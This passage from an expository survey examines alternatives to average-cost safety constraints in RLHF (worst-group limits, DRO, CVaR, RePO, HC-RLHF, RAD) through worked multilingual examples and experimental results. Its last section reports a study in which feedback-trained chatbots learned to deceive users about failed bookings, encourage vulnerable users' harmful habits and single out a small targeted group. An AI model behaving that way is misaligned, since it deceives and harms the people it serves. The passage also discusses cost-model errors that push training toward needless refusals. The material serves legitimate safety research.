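Even then, accuracy in the smallest group of bird photographs was 15.4 points lower on test data than on training data, compared with 1.0 point in the largest group. A limit can therefore hold for a small group in training but fail in use. Sagawa and colleagues responded by adding a margin to each group's loss, proportional to 1/√n for a group with n examples. This raised worst-group accuracy on the birds to 90.5% but lowered average accuracy by 2.9 points. In the three-language example, C's margin would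 be nearly ten times A's.

Checking the limit in C would take more data than the example's 100 prompts. To be 95% confident that the harm rate there is below 1%, a developer would need 299 responses to separate prompts, none of them harmful. To have the same confidence about 100 groups at once, the developer would need about 760 responses per group, using a simple correction for multiple tests. For training, *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization with Flexible Sample Queries* (Bai, Yu and colleagues, 2025) gives a near-optimal sample requirement of order m·log(m)/ε² for m groups and an error tolerance ε. This result assumes convex losses, which neural networks don't have. Going from 3 groups to 100 would multiply the total by about 140, and halving the tolerance would multiply it by four.

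A developer could keep the average but give every group an equal share of it. With three languages, a 1% limit on the average would then guarantee each one a harm rate of at most 3%, by the t/p bound. But equal shares don't adapt to groups that are harder than others. When Sagawa and colleagues sampled groups equally on a task of judging whether two sentences contradict each other, worst-group accuracy was 64.8%, slightly below the 66.4% from ordinary training, while Group DRO reached 77.7%.

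None of these methods determines which groups belong on the list. Sagawa and colleagues chose theirs using prior knowledge of the misleading patterns a classifier might learn, such as identifying a bird by its background. The choice is harder when groups overlap. Suppose minors send a tenth of the prompts in every language, and the developer sets a 1% limit for each language and another for minors as a whole. Both limits could be met even if minors who write in language C had a harm rate of 10%, because they send a tenth of the prompts in C and a hundredth of all minors' prompts.

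Diana and colleagues' method allows groups to overlap, so a developer can add "minors who write in C" to the list. But there are soon too many groups for the data. Fifty languages, five age bands and four regions make 1,000 intersections, so a test of 10,000 prompts has an average of only ten for each. Searching for harmed subgroups that nobody listed is also a difficult problem.

### Limits over a set of distributions

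Distributionally robust optimization in its general form needs no list. It requires

E_Q[C] ≤ t for every prompt distribution Q within distance ρ of the original distribution P.

For the distances considered first here, each Q contains the same prompts as P but at different frequencies. The worst-group constraint is the special case in which the set of Qs contains every mixture of the named groups.

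Whether a radius ρ covers a group depends on the group's share. For a group with share p, take the distribution Q that contains only the group's prompts. It multiplies their probabilities by 1/p and sets all others to zero. The KL divergence from P to Q is the average under Q of the logarithm of this ratio, which is log(1/p). The chi-squared divergence is the average under P of the squared difference between the ratio and 1:

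p·(1/p − 1)² + (1 − p)·(0 − 1)² = 1/p − 1.

| Group's share | Ratio 1/p | KL distance | Chi-squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 0.7 | 1 |
| 10% | 10 | 2.3 | 9 |
| 5% | 20 | 3.0 | 19 |
| 1% | 100 | 4.6 | 99 |

A DRO constraint with one of these radii guarantees that the mean cost is at most t for every group of that share or larger. Radii from different papers are not always comparable. *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Levy, Carmon and colleagues, 2020) includes a factor of one half in the chi-squared distance, so the radius for a 1% group is 49.5. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) uses the same definition as the table but proves its guarantee with a radius of (1/p − 1)². For a 1% group this is 9,801, which is sufficient but about a hundred times larger than necessary.

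CVaR belongs to this family as well. The reweighting definition from Agrawal and colleagues limits the ratio itself and not an average distance:

CVaR_α(C) = max over Q of E_Q[C], where Q(x) ≤ P(x)/α for every case x.

Levy and colleagues note that this equals Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula, by a standard duality argument. In the earlier example of ten responses, no response may have a probability above 0.1/0.2 = 0.5 at α = 20%. The worst Q puts 0.5 on each of the two highest costs, 9 and 4, which gives the same 6.5 as before. Some papers, including *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025), write the cap as 1/(1 − α), where α is 0.95 for a 5% tail. A group with a share of at least α has a ratio of at most 1/α, so its distribution is in the set and the last section's guarantee follows.

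The three kinds of set differ in what else they contain. In the next table, each set is just large enough to cover every group that makes up 5% of the prompts. Each case is a prompt, and its harm rate is that of its language.

| Set of distributions | Worst-case harm rate of the three-language model | Highest harm rate of a 1% group under a 1% limit |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio at most 20 (CVaR) | 9.6% | 5% |
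| Chi-squared distance at most 19 | 18.1% | 2.3% |
| KL distance at most 3.0 | 30.8% | 1.3% |

A limit on distance lets Q concentrate on a few prompts as long as it changes the rest less. The worst Q multiplies the frequency of C's prompts by about 44 in the chi-squared set and about 77 in the KL set. This protects small groups more than CVaR does, but it makes the constraint much harder to meet. If the goal is only to protect groups of 5% or more, CVaR is exact and the other two are stricter than necessary.

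Other distances have no fixed relation to group size. Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, train language models without group labels using either KL or the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far examples must move to turn one distribution into another. Under the Wasserstein distance, if two languages are equally small, the one whose prompts are less like everyone else's is farther from P. The protection a language gets therefore depends on how the developer measures the similarity of prompts.

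### When the worst cases are noise

A list of groups specifies where training should look for harm. Without one, DRO puts more weight on any inputs with a high measured cost, including inputs whose cost the cost model overestimates.

Suppose the cost model wrongly scores every response except a refusal as harmful for 200 harmless prompts in language A, perhaps medical questions that mention poisons. At α = 5%, the worst 500 of the 10,000 prompts are now these 200, all 100 in C and 200 of those in B, and the measured CVaR is 48.8%. Removing all harm from C would lower it only to 41.2%, while refusing the 200 harmless questions would lower it to 9.6%. The constraint therefore pushes training much harder toward useless refusals than toward protecting speakers of C. Under a worst-group constraint, the same errors would affect only A's limit, and C's multiplier would keep rising until C was safe.

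Chance can mislead training in the same way. Duchi and colleagues illustrate this with a small prediction problem in which 85% of the data comes from a group with a lot of random variation and 15% from a group with none. Ordinary training mostly ignores the minority. DRO applied to individual losses doesn't find the minority either, because its worst-case distribution consists mainly of majority examples with large random errors. When Duchi and colleagues instead applied DRO to the expected loss for each input, it picked out examples that the model served badly.

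For a chatbot, this is the last section's CVaR over prompts' harm rates, and estimating it requires several responses to each prompt. Duchi and colleagues' bound on the estimation error shrinks with the square root of the number of inputs or the number of observations per input, whichever is smaller. With one response per prompt, the bound is no tighter for 10,000 prompts than for one. Sampling more responses also can't correct a cost model that makes the same mistake every time.

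The last section showed that CVaR loses its connection to groups when the developer applies it to yes-or-no verdicts on single responses. Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016) proved in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* that the same is true for a broad family of distances that includes KL and chi-squared. As long as the worst-case error rate is below 100%, it ranks models in the same order as the average error rate. With the radii from the last table, any model with an average harm rate of 0.955% has a worst-case rate of 43% for chi-squared and 76% for KL.

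In *DORO*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) measured the effect of noise on real data. They trained classifiers to predict reoffending from about 5,000 records and tested them on four overlapping groups: white people, people of other races, men and women. CVaR and chi-squared DRO did worse than ordinary training both on average and in the worst group, and their accuracy jumped up and down during training. They then removed the 1,000 records that an ordinary model fitted worst, and DRO became accurate and stable. When they flipped 20% of the remaining labels at random, ordinary training did slightly worse and DRO did much worse. They acknowledge that they may have removed some genuine records, so the removal experiment is weaker evidence about noise than the label-flipping experiment, where they knew which labels were wrong.

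Their remedy is to discard a small share of the highest-loss cases at each step and apply DRO to the rest. This improved accuracy and stability on the original records, but it only helps groups clearly larger than the discarded share. In the three-language example, discarding the 1% of prompts with the highest costs would remove all of language C, and the CVaR of the rest would be only 1.7%. A rule based only on costs cannot distinguish 100 scoring errors from 100 people whom the model treats badly.

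### Users who leave the average

The share p has been a fixed number so far. Hashimoto and colleagues studied what happens when it depends on how well the model serves each group. In their model, a group's number of users changes by the rule

users next round = users now × ν(group's loss) + new arrivals,

where ν is the fraction who stay, which falls as the loss rises. The developer retrains on the data of whoever is left.

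Suppose two groups want opposite predictions, −1 and +1, and the loss is the squared distance from what each wants. If the groups are the same size, the prediction that minimises average loss is 0, and everyone has a loss of 1. If the second group grows to 60%, that prediction moves to 0.2, and the losses become 1.44 for the first group and 0.64 for the second. Under Hashimoto and colleagues' retention rule, ν = exp(−loss), 24% of the first group stay and 53% of the second. Before new users arrive, the second group makes up 77% of those who remain, so the next model will favour it even more. Hashimoto and colleagues proved that the equal split is unstable even with new arrivals, so any small disturbance leads away from it.

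The three-language model has a simpler version of the problem, in which the average improves because people leave. Suppose that each month every language loses a fraction of its users equal to its harm rate, and no new users arrive. After five months, C's share of users has fallen from 1% to 0.08%, and the average harm rate has fallen from 0.955% to 0.59%, although the responses haven't changed. The model could then harm speakers of C every time and still meet the 1% limit. A separate limit for C wouldn't loosen as its users left, although the data for checking it would run out.

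To test the idea on people, Hashimoto and colleagues trained autocomplete systems on 366,361 tweets in African-American English and Standard American English, in varying proportions. They collected 1,000 responses from crowdworkers who had retyped tweets in one dialect or the other, and used them to simulate how the user base would change. For the minority dialect, chi-squared DRO raised median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5 and the share who would keep using the system from 70% to 85%. Both measures fell slightly for the majority dialect.

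This is good evidence that poor service can drive a group away, but the users' departure over time was simulated. The evidence also doesn't transfer directly to harmful responses, because a user who asks for help with a crime and gets it may be more likely to return. And the feedback loop occurs only if the developer takes the averaging distribution from current use rather than from a fixed set of test prompts.

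### Levelling down, refusals and total harm

If a rule required equal harm rates in all languages, a developer could comply by making the model worse in A. Philosophers call this levelling down. Diana and colleagues make this objection to rules that require equal error rates, using the example of software that predicts which children are at risk of harm. Most of the families concerned are disadvantaged, so increasing errors for one group to match another would help nobody.

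A worst-group rule doesn't reward raising the harm rate in A, because doing so never brings C closer to its limit. Diana and colleagues give a short proof that no group is worse off under this rule than under equal error rates. If a model has the same error rate in every group, the model with the lowest possible worst-group rate must have a worst-group rate no higher than that shared rate, so none of its groups can exceed it.

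Group DRO alone can still let rates rise in groups other than the worst one. If the rate in C can't be reduced below 5%, the rate in A could rise from 0.5% to 5% without affecting the maximum. Diana and colleagues avoid this by minimising the overall average while keeping each group within its limit. *Lexicographically Fair Learning* (2021) proposes minimising the highest group error first, then the second highest among the models that achieve that minimum, and so on.

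A more practical worry is that a model can meet every group's limit on harm by refusing every request, so the limits only make sense alongside a goal of helpfulness. With separate multipliers, training doesn't directly push the model to refuse more in a language that is already under its limit, although changes made for C can spill over into A. Speakers of C face the larger danger, because if the model can't tell harmful requests from harmless ones in C, the easiest way to meet the limit is to refuse most of them. To prevent that, a developer needs to set a minimum level of helpfulness for each group as well as a maximum level of harm.

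One group can also make the whole problem unsolvable. Diana and colleagues' method works only if the limit is at least as high as the best achievable worst-group error. A chatbot can refuse in any language, so there should be few groups in which actual harm is impossible to reduce. But if the cost model scored at least 5% of responses in C as harmful whatever the chatbot wrote, including refusals, a 1% limit would be out of reach. C's multiplier would rise without end, and training would give up more and more helpfulness without ever meeting the limit. The developer could find the lowest achievable rate first and set C's limit there, or repair the cost model for C. Either is better than dropping C from the list, which would remove its protection.

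The most serious objection to worst-group limits is that they can increase total harm. Suppose the developer could choose between the original three-language model and one with a harm rate of exactly 1% in every language. The original produces 95.5 harmful responses per 10,000 and the alternative produces 100. If every harmful response is equally bad, whoever receives it, the original is better, but a worst-group limit of 1% would rule it out. In a more extreme case, if lowering C's rate from 1.1% to 1% meant raising A's from 0.1% to 0.9%, meeting the limit would add 76 harmful responses in A to prevent a tenth of one in C. Ramesh and colleagues concede that a worst-group objective may be too conservative and may lower average performance, and they also explore a compromise between worst-group and average performance.

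Hashimoto and colleagues connect their approach to the philosopher John Rawls, who argued that a just society makes its worst-off group as well off as possible. They note that it is open to the same criticisms as Rawls's view, including the economist John Harsanyi's case for utilitarianism with diminishing returns. That view adds up everyone's welfare but gives a loss more weight when it falls on someone who is already badly off. In the choice above, the second model can come out better on this view without any special rule for groups. If, for example, the badness of a person's situation grows with the square of their harm rate, the original model is about 16 times worse than the one with 1% everywhere. The lopsided trade also comes out worse by this measure. So one can care about total harm and still object to an average that allows 40% of responses in one language to be harmful.

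Total harm also depends on who can be hurt. When a chatbot explains how to make a weapon, the potential victims face the same danger whatever language the request was in. This seems to favour counting all harmful responses equally, but people who want such instructions can translate their requests into language C, where the model is least safe. The average over today's prompts would then underestimate total harm, while a limit that holds in every language would still hold however those requests shifted between languages.

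## Training experiments that replace the average over the same prompts

The guarantees in the last two sections assume that training can meet the constraint. Several teams have tried alternatives to the mean in training runs. The experiments in this section keep the same prompts at the same frequencies and change only how training combines the costs. Nearly all compare the new rule with Safe RLHF, which limits the mean cost, so they can show whether the new rule leaves fewer unsafe responses.

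### Removing the credit for very safe responses

To prevent safety compensation, Peng and colleagues replace each cost C with its positive part, {C}⁺ = max(C, 0), in a method called Rectified Policy Optimization (RePO). The training problem becomes

min over the model, max over λ ≥ 0, of −E[R] + λ·E[{C}⁺],

together with the usual penalty for moving away from the reference model. The expectation of {C}⁺ is zero only when every response is safe. If λ can grow without limit, any unsafe response makes the penalty infinite. Peng and colleagues prove that the problem is then equivalent to the original requirement that every response be safe.

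In a real run, λ follows the rule

λ(new) = min(λ + α·(mean positive cost in the batch), λ_max),

where α is again a step size. Take the two-prompt example, with costs of −10 and +5. The mean cost is −2.5, so Safe RLHF would lower λ. The mean positive cost is 2.5, so RePO raises it, and it never comes down again. The update also depends on the response. For a safe response, training pursues only helpfulness. For an unsafe one, it sets helpfulness against cost, with a weight of λ on cost.

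Peng and colleagues first tested this on three sets of prompts, chosen so that Alpaca-7B's mean cost started above zero, near zero and below zero. On the third set, the model already met the limit, although nearly half its responses were unsafe. Safe RLHF made no further progress on that set. Across five random seeds, about a third of the 128 responses in each batch were still unsafe at the end of training with Safe RLHF, compared with a few with RePO.

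They then compared finished models trained from Alpaca-7B and from Llama-3.2-3B, another small open model. One of the methods compared was SACPO, which trains for helpfulness and safety in separate steps. The table gives the results from the 2024 version of their paper. The first two columns of figures come from the cost model that had guided training, which scored responses to test prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, the dataset that Dai and colleagues compiled. The last column comes from OpenAI's GPT-4o, which judged responses to 518 prompts from five test sets.

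| Starting model | Method | Mean cost | Safe, by cost model | Safe, by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% |
| | Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
| | SACPO | −8.32 | 80.7% | 59.5% |
| | RePO | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | None | 7.51 | 41.6% | 22.0% |
| | Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% |
| | SACPO | 4.12 | 53.7% | 25.0% |
| | RePO | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% |

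In the Safe RLHF result on Llama, safe responses offset many unsafe ones in the average. The mean cost is far below the limit of zero, yet the same cost model rates 23% of the responses unsafe. RePO reduced that share to 8.5%. The reward model also rated RePO's responses slightly more helpful than those of the starting models, by 1.01 points for Alpaca and 0.16 for Llama, while Safe RLHF's responses scored 0.71 and 1.20 points lower than the starting models'.

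It's less clear that counting only positive costs made the difference. RePO also reached a lower mean cost, which a stricter limit on the mean might have achieved too. In the table, Safe RLHF on Alpaca and RePO on Llama have almost the same mean cost (−12.50 and −12.43) and almost the same safe share (90.6% and 91.5%). This hints that much of RePO's gain could come from penalizing cost more heavily overall, but the evidence is weak because the starting models differ. A direct test would lower Safe RLHF's limit until both methods reached the same mean on the same model. The training runs also differ in other ways. For Alpaca, Peng and colleagues used the first of three Safe RLHF versions that Dai and colleagues had released. For Llama, they trained both models themselves but gave RePO a learning rate 2.5 times as high.

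The proof's guarantee also doesn't hold for RePO in practice. Peng and colleagues capped λ at 15 for Alpaca and 80 for Llama to keep training under control, and with a finite λ, training can accept an unsafe response if it is helpful enough.

The penalty is also still an average that weights each prompt by how often it occurs. Suppose that in the three-language example every unsafe response costs +5, and that languages A and B have become completely safe. Unsafe responses in C then make up 0.4% of all responses, or about one in every two batches of 128, and the mean positive cost is 0.02. With the step size of 0.1 that Peng and colleagues used for Alpaca, λ would need 7,000 steps to climb from 1 to its cap of 15, compared with 56 steps if half of all responses were unsafe. However, λ never falls in RePO, so C keeps the benefit of whatever weight λ reached while the other languages were still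 unsafe. C would lose that benefit under Safe RLHF.

RePO takes the positive part of each cost and then averages. *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, whose method is CS-RLHF, does these steps in the opposite order, and its fixed penalty is

λ·max(E[C] − t, 0).

For costs of −10 and +5 and a limit of zero, RePO's penalty is 2.5λ and this penalty is zero. The three-language model's average harm rate of 0.955% is below the 1% limit, so the model would incur no penalty for its responses in C. A theorem in the paper shows that a large enough λ keeps the excess over the limit as small as the developer likes, but the theorem covers only the mean's excess.

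CS-RLHF's cost model is a classifier with an output between 0 and 1, so no response can offset harmful ones with a large negative score, although harmless responses still lower the average. Human evaluators preferred CS-RLHF's responses in about 60% of comparisons, for both helpfulness and harmlessness. CS-RLHF uses both a new penalty and a new cost model, and these comparisons don't separate their effects.

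### Confidence that the mean is under the limit

Training estimates the mean from samples, so a model can appear to meet the limit when its true mean cost is too high. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, added a separate test to catch this. Their method, HC-RLHF, sets some prompts aside before training. It trains a model on the rest under a deliberately pessimistic limit, which adds a multiple of the standard deviation of the costs to their mean. It then draws responses to the m prompts it set aside and accepts the model only if

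mean cost + 1.28·s/√m ≤ t,

where s is the standard deviation of those costs and 1.28 is the factor for 90% confidence with a large sample. If the model fails, the method returns no model, and the developer can go back to the old one.

The 90% means that the procedure has at most a 10% chance of returning a model whose true mean cost is over the limit. It does not mean that 90% of responses are safe, or that a given user has a 90% chance of getting a safe one.

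If the three-language model had an observed harm rate of 0.955% on 4,000 held-out prompts, the left-hand side of the test would be 1.15%, and the model would fail a 1% limit. With the same observed rate on about 77,000 prompts, it would pass, even though its harm rate in language C would still be 40%. More test data makes the developer more certain of the average, which here makes it easier to release a model that is dangerous for one group. The pessimistic limit in training discourages spread a little because it includes the standard deviation, but unusually safe responses raise the standard deviation just as unusually harmful ones do.

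Chittepu and colleagues checked the guarantee by running the whole procedure 30 times on Qwen2-1.5B, with 1,000 training examples and a limit of zero. No run returned a model with a mean over the limit. If the runs were independent, this would rule out a failure rate above about 9.5% with 95% confidence, which is consistent with the 10% tolerance. However, the training sets were resampled from the same data, so the runs were less independent than runs on 30 fresh datasets would be. Every model also passed the held-out test, so the experiment did not show the test rejecting a bad one.

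In a second experiment, on Llama-3.2-3B, Chittepu and colleagues used 72,000 examples for training and 4,000 for the held-out test. They trained one model with each method at each of five limits and measured each model's mean cost on a large separate dataset.

| Limit on mean cost | Safe RLHF | HC-RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Met | Met |
| −4 | Met | Met |
| −7 | Met | Met |
| −9 | Not met | Met |
| −12 | Not met | Met |

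Safe RLHF missed the two strictest limits, which supports the case for a separate test. But the table has only one run per cell, so it can't show how often either method fails, as Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge. It also doesn't show by how much Safe RLHF missed the limits. A model with a mean cost of −11.9 would miss the last limit and could still have very few harmful responses.

The guarantee applies only if prompts follow the same distribution after release as before. Chittepu and colleagues warn that harmful prompts that were rare in training may become more common, and that users may reword requests to evade detection. The assumption would also fail if the share of users who write in language C grew, even if no one tried to misuse the model.

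### Putting more weight on the worst costs

*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) tests a method called RAD, which compares the costs of two models rank by rank. One sorts the costs of the new model's responses from lowest to highest, does the same for the starting model, and compares the two lists at each position. If the new model has a lower or equal cost at every position, its costs are stochastically smaller, a relation known as first-order stochastic dominance. The constraint that RAD enforces is

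average over positions of max(old cost − new cost, 0) ≥ κ,

where κ is the improvement that the developer requires, set to 10 in the experiments.

This constraint rewards improvement but doesn't penalise getting worse, so it doesn't guarantee dominance. Suppose the starting model has two responses with costs of −4 and +4, and the new model's responses cost −26 and +8. The first position improves by 22 and the second, which gets worse, counts as zero. The average improvement is therefore 11 and the new model passes, although its unsafe response has twice the cost it had before. The mean cost has fallen from 0 to −9, which would fail Safe RLHF's constraint at a limit of −10.

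RAD's constraint is loose because, by an identity in the paper, the average improvement minus the average worsening equals the fall in the mean. The improvement is therefore at least as large as the fall in the mean, so any model whose mean falls by 10 meets RAD's constraint with κ = 10. With equal weights on all positions, RAD's constraint is weaker than a limit on the mean. According to the paper, the worsening term typically approaches zero towards the end of training, but the constraint doesn't require that.

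RAD also lets a developer weight positions unequally. Putting all the weight on the worst 10% of positions makes the comparison one of CVaR, while concentrating it around the 90th percentile corresponds to VaR. Other schemes increase the weight gradually with cost. The experiments used Qwen2.5-3B and prompts from BeaverTails, a safety dataset, with three runs per method. The Safe RLHF baseline had a limit of −10 because the starting model's mean cost was close to zero. The trained cost model classified responses to BeaverTails test prompts as safe or unsafe. For HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts not used in training, GPT-4o-mini chose the less harmful of two responses.

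| Method | Safe responses (± standard deviation) | HarmBench against Safe RLHF: win / tie / loss |
|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | 93% ± 0 | – |
| RAD, equal weights | 92% ± 5 | 38.0% / 22.2% / 39.8% |
| RAD, VaR | 88% ± 10 | 39.6% / 28.6% / 31.8% |
| RAD, CVaR | 97% ± 0 | 28.6% / 46.5% / 24.9% |
| RAD, linear weights | 94% ± 3 | 34.2% / 37.0% / 28.9% |
| RAD, Wang weights | 96% ± 0 | 24.7% / 49.7% / 25.5% |
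| RAD, power weights | 96% ± 1 | 30.4% / 48.9% / 20.7% |
| RAD, exponential weights | 96% ± 1 | 28.0% / 52.2% / 19.9% |

The CVaR version cut the share of unsafe responses from 7% to 3%, and the improvement was consistent. Its average cost was slightly higher than Safe RLHF's, but its cost in the worst tenth of responses was much lower, as a CVaR constraint should produce. It was also somewhat less helpful, as the reward model scored Safe RLHF's responses higher more often. The versions with Wang, power and exponential weights cut the unsafe share to 4% and were about as helpful as Safe RLHF.

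The VaR version had the lowest safe share, which fits the theory that a chance constraint does not control costs beyond its threshold. This is weak evidence, because the VaR results varied so much between runs that the five-point shortfall could easily be chance. The version with equal weights did about as well as Safe RLHF, as expected, since its constraint is no stricter than a limit on the mean.

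On HarmBench the differences were smaller. All the RAD versions and Safe RLHF beat the starting model, with win rates of 67% to 77%. Against Safe RLHF, the power and exponential versions did best, leading by about 10 and 8 points. The CVaR version led by under 4 points, less than the 7 or 8 points by which its win and loss rates each varied between runs. The VaR version, which had the lowest safe share, still won more often than it lost. So the cost model's ranking on familiar prompts did not carry over to unfamiliar ones.

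Because all these versions are law-invariant, none of them steers the remaining harm away from any particular group of users.

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization via Risk-aware Stepwise Alignment* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) applies a risk measure at each token instead of once to the whole response. Such nested measures are more cautious because the caution builds up at each step. Suppose a model makes two choices in a row, each between two equally likely words, and the four possible responses have costs of 0, 0, 0 and 8. The mean is 2, and CVaR at a tail share of 50% is 4. Taking the worse half at the second choice, and then the worse half of those results at the first, gives 8.

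The method, called RSA, trains first for helpfulness and then for safety, without adjusting a multiplier during training. In the training loss, the risk measure applies to how far the model's token probabilities have moved from those of the helpful model. Harmfulness enters only through human comparisons of responses, so any effect on rare harmful responses is indirect. The theory also guarantees improvement only on average over prompts. RSA may protect a user from an unlucky continuation of their own prompt, but a prompt that nearly always gets a harmful response still counts only in proportion to its frequency.

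Zhang and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B on about 27,000 comparisons and tested it on 83 prompts meant to provoke harmful responses. In evaluations by another language model, DeepSeek-R1, RSA balanced helpfulness and safety better than Safe RLHF or SACPO, and its safety scores varied less. The researchers also trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct and tested it on R-Judge, a set of 569 conversations covering 27 risk scenarios. With the CVaR version of RSA, the model correctly identified 81% of the unsafe conversations and 49% of the safe ones. Before this training, the model scored 64% and 40%, and with SACPO it scored 83% and 23%. RSA therefore raised fewer false alarms than SACPO. However, a model that can recognise harm in a conversation may still produce harmful responses.

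Like RSA, the risk-conditioned fine-tuning that Liu and colleagues proposed still averages over prompts.

### Which model decides what is safe

Most of these results depend on the cost model that guided training. A language model can learn to exploit that model's mistakes, and the same mistakes then raise its test score. Peng and colleagues also used GPT-4o as a judge, which gives some idea of the size of the problem. On a sample of 100 PKU-SafeRLHF test prompts, GPT-4o rated 94% of RePO's Alpaca responses safe, close to the cost model's 96% on the full test set. For Safe RLHF, GPT-4o's figure was 81% and the cost model's was 91%. Both judges rated RePO safer, but GPT-4o's safety rates were lower for both methods.

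Peng and colleagues didn't use the cost model on the other four test sets, because they doubted its accuracy on prompts unlike those it was trained on. The same doubt applies to the scores that guide training.

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* identifies a fault in how Safe RLHF's cost model learns. A prompt with k responses has k "safe" or "unsafe" labels but k(k − 1)/2 comparisons, so the comparisons can outweigh the labels. A safe response that is judged less safe than other safe responses can then get a cost above zero. In one example, a novelist asks how a character could realistically pick a lock and is told that nobody can do it without a lockpick and that one should call a locksmith or wait. Safe RLHF's cost model gave this harmless reply a positive cost of 0.80. Under RePO, negative costs don't offset such mistakes, so they count in full and push the model towards needless refusals.

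Chittepu and colleagues dropped the labels and trained HC-RLHF's cost model only on comparisons, so its scores have no natural zero. A limit of zero or −12 therefore doesn't correspond to a fixed level of harm, and a 90% guarantee of meeting that limit doesn't guarantee any particular level of harm either. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* describes the same kind of training for its cost model. Its starting model had a mean cost of about zero and a safe share of 55%, so "safe" there may mean little more than "less harmful than a typical response from the starting model". The methods can still be compared because they all used the same scores, but 97% is hard to interpret as an absolute level of safety.

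Judges not used in training found smaller differences. On the 83 provocative prompts, GPT-4 preferred HC-RLHF 23 times and Safe RLHF 14 times, with 46 ties. Two equally good models would show a gap at least this large about one time in five. On 100 other test prompts, HC-RLHF won 46 to 29 on harmlessness and 55 to 30 on helpfulness.

### Results for different kinds of prompts

None of these papers breaks its main results down by language or user group, though some break them down by type of harm. Chittepu and colleagues, for example, found that HC-RLHF did at least as well as Safe RLHF in each of eight categories, including crime, privacy and social bias. But a model could be safe on average in all eight categories and still be unsafe in every category in one language.

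Peng and colleagues' five test sets come closest to a breakdown by group, but they differ in topic, not in who sent the prompts. The table shows the share of responses that GPT-4o rated safe.

| Test set | Prompts | Alpaca: Safe RLHF | Alpaca: RePO | Llama: Safe RLHF | Llama: RePO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF sample | 100 | 81.0% | 94.0% | 73.0% | 86.0% |
| Malicious instructions | 100 | 66.3% | 84.7% | 50.0% | 71.4% |
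| Controversial topics | 40 | 50.0% | 67.5% | 42.5% | 70.0% |
| Hateful content | 178 | 42.7% | 66.7% | 42.6% | 68.0% |
| Physical safety | 100 | 22.0% | 49.0% | 24.0% | 49.0% |

RePO improved every set, and its largest gain on Alpaca, in percentage points, was on the worst one, physical safety. The prompts in that set ask for dangerous everyday advice, such as a reason to hold soda in one's mouth for an hour to remove plaque. But the remaining harm became more uneven. With Safe RLHF on Alpaca, the unsafe share for physical safety was about 4 times that of the PKU-SafeRLHF sample (78% against 19%). With RePO it was 8.5 times (51% against 6%). The ratio also rose on Llama, from 2.8 to 3.6. Training used only PKU-SafeRLHF prompts, so this pattern probably reflects how well safety carries over to new topics more than the form of the constraint.

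The overall figure also depends on the mix of prompts. RePO's 72.0% on Alpaca is an average over these 518 prompts. If nine tenths of the prompts had come from the PKU-SafeRLHF set and one tenth from physical safety, the same model would have scored 89.5%.

Most of the papers take their training prompts and human comparisons from PKU-SafeRLHF or BeaverTails, two closely related datasets, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement across independent datasets would be. CS-RLHF is a partial exception because it uses its own data for the cost model. If the two datasets contain few prompts of some kind, most of the experiments do too. The models are also small, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. Larger models might face milder trade-offs between groups because they have more spare capacity, but extra capacity doesn't correct a cost model's wrong scores.

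The overall share of safe responses could improve greatly while outcomes for one group got worse. In the RAD experiment, 7% of Safe RLHF's responses were unsafe, compared with 3% for the CVaR version. Suppose the 7% were spread evenly across all users, but the 3% all went to speakers of a language that accounts for 5% of the prompts. The overall harm rate would fall by more than half, while the rate for that language would rise from 7% to 60%.

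## Training experiments with groups of users

Unlike the experiments described so far, one by Williams, Carroll and colleagues tracked which users received the remaining harm. In it, a chatbot learned to identify a small group of users and harm them while treating everyone else well. Other teams have tried to train models that serve every group, but nearly all measured how well a model fits each group's preferences, not how much harm it does.

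### A chatbot that targets 2% of its users

Companies that run chatbots get free feedback from users, such as a thumbs up or down. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied what a model learns from this feedback. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model that already had safety training. In each round the model talked to simulated users, and a second language model, playing the user, rated its replies from 1 to 10. They then trained the model towards the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations and away from the worst-rated sixteenth.

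The experiments used four settings. In the first, a user tells a therapy chatbot about a temptation, such as drugs or theft, and likes to be encouraged. In the second, a booking tool fails and the user can't see the error. In the third, a user is wondering whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. In the fourth, a user's questions reveal their political views. When harmful behaviour could win over every simulated user, the model learned it in all four settings within a few rounds. For example, it told users that failed bookings had succeeded, and it advised a pharmacist with a gambling habit on how to take medication from work and sell it.

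Most real people would not reward such advice, so Williams and colleagues then mixed two kinds of user in the therapy setting. Notes at the start of each conversation described some users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and these users rated harmful encouragement highly. The notes described the others as independent, and their ratings favoured sound advice. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to encourage their harmful habits while advising everyone else appropriately. The effect showed little sign of weakening at smaller shares of vulnerable users.

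The model could identify vulnerable users without notes describing them as gullible. Half the users in the follow-up runs were vulnerable, and in some of these runs the notes differed only in the user's favourite colour, which was red for vulnerable users and blue for the others. The model learned to use this cue faster than it had learned to use gullibility. When the opening messages were identical and the model had to infer the user's type from the conversation, 75% of conversations with vulnerable users became harmful, compared with 20% of those with other users. Since an arbitrary trait like favourite colour works as a cue, a language or dialect presumably would too.

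Two remedies had limited success. Williams and colleagues mixed in standard safety data, up to 75% of the training examples, but the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting barely declined. They also used GPT-4o-mini to remove conversations it classified as harmful before each round of training. This often helped, but in the therapy and political settings the model could still learn to be consistently harmful from the borderline conversations that passed the filter. In the booking setting, the model stopped lying about bookings and started talking users out of their trips.

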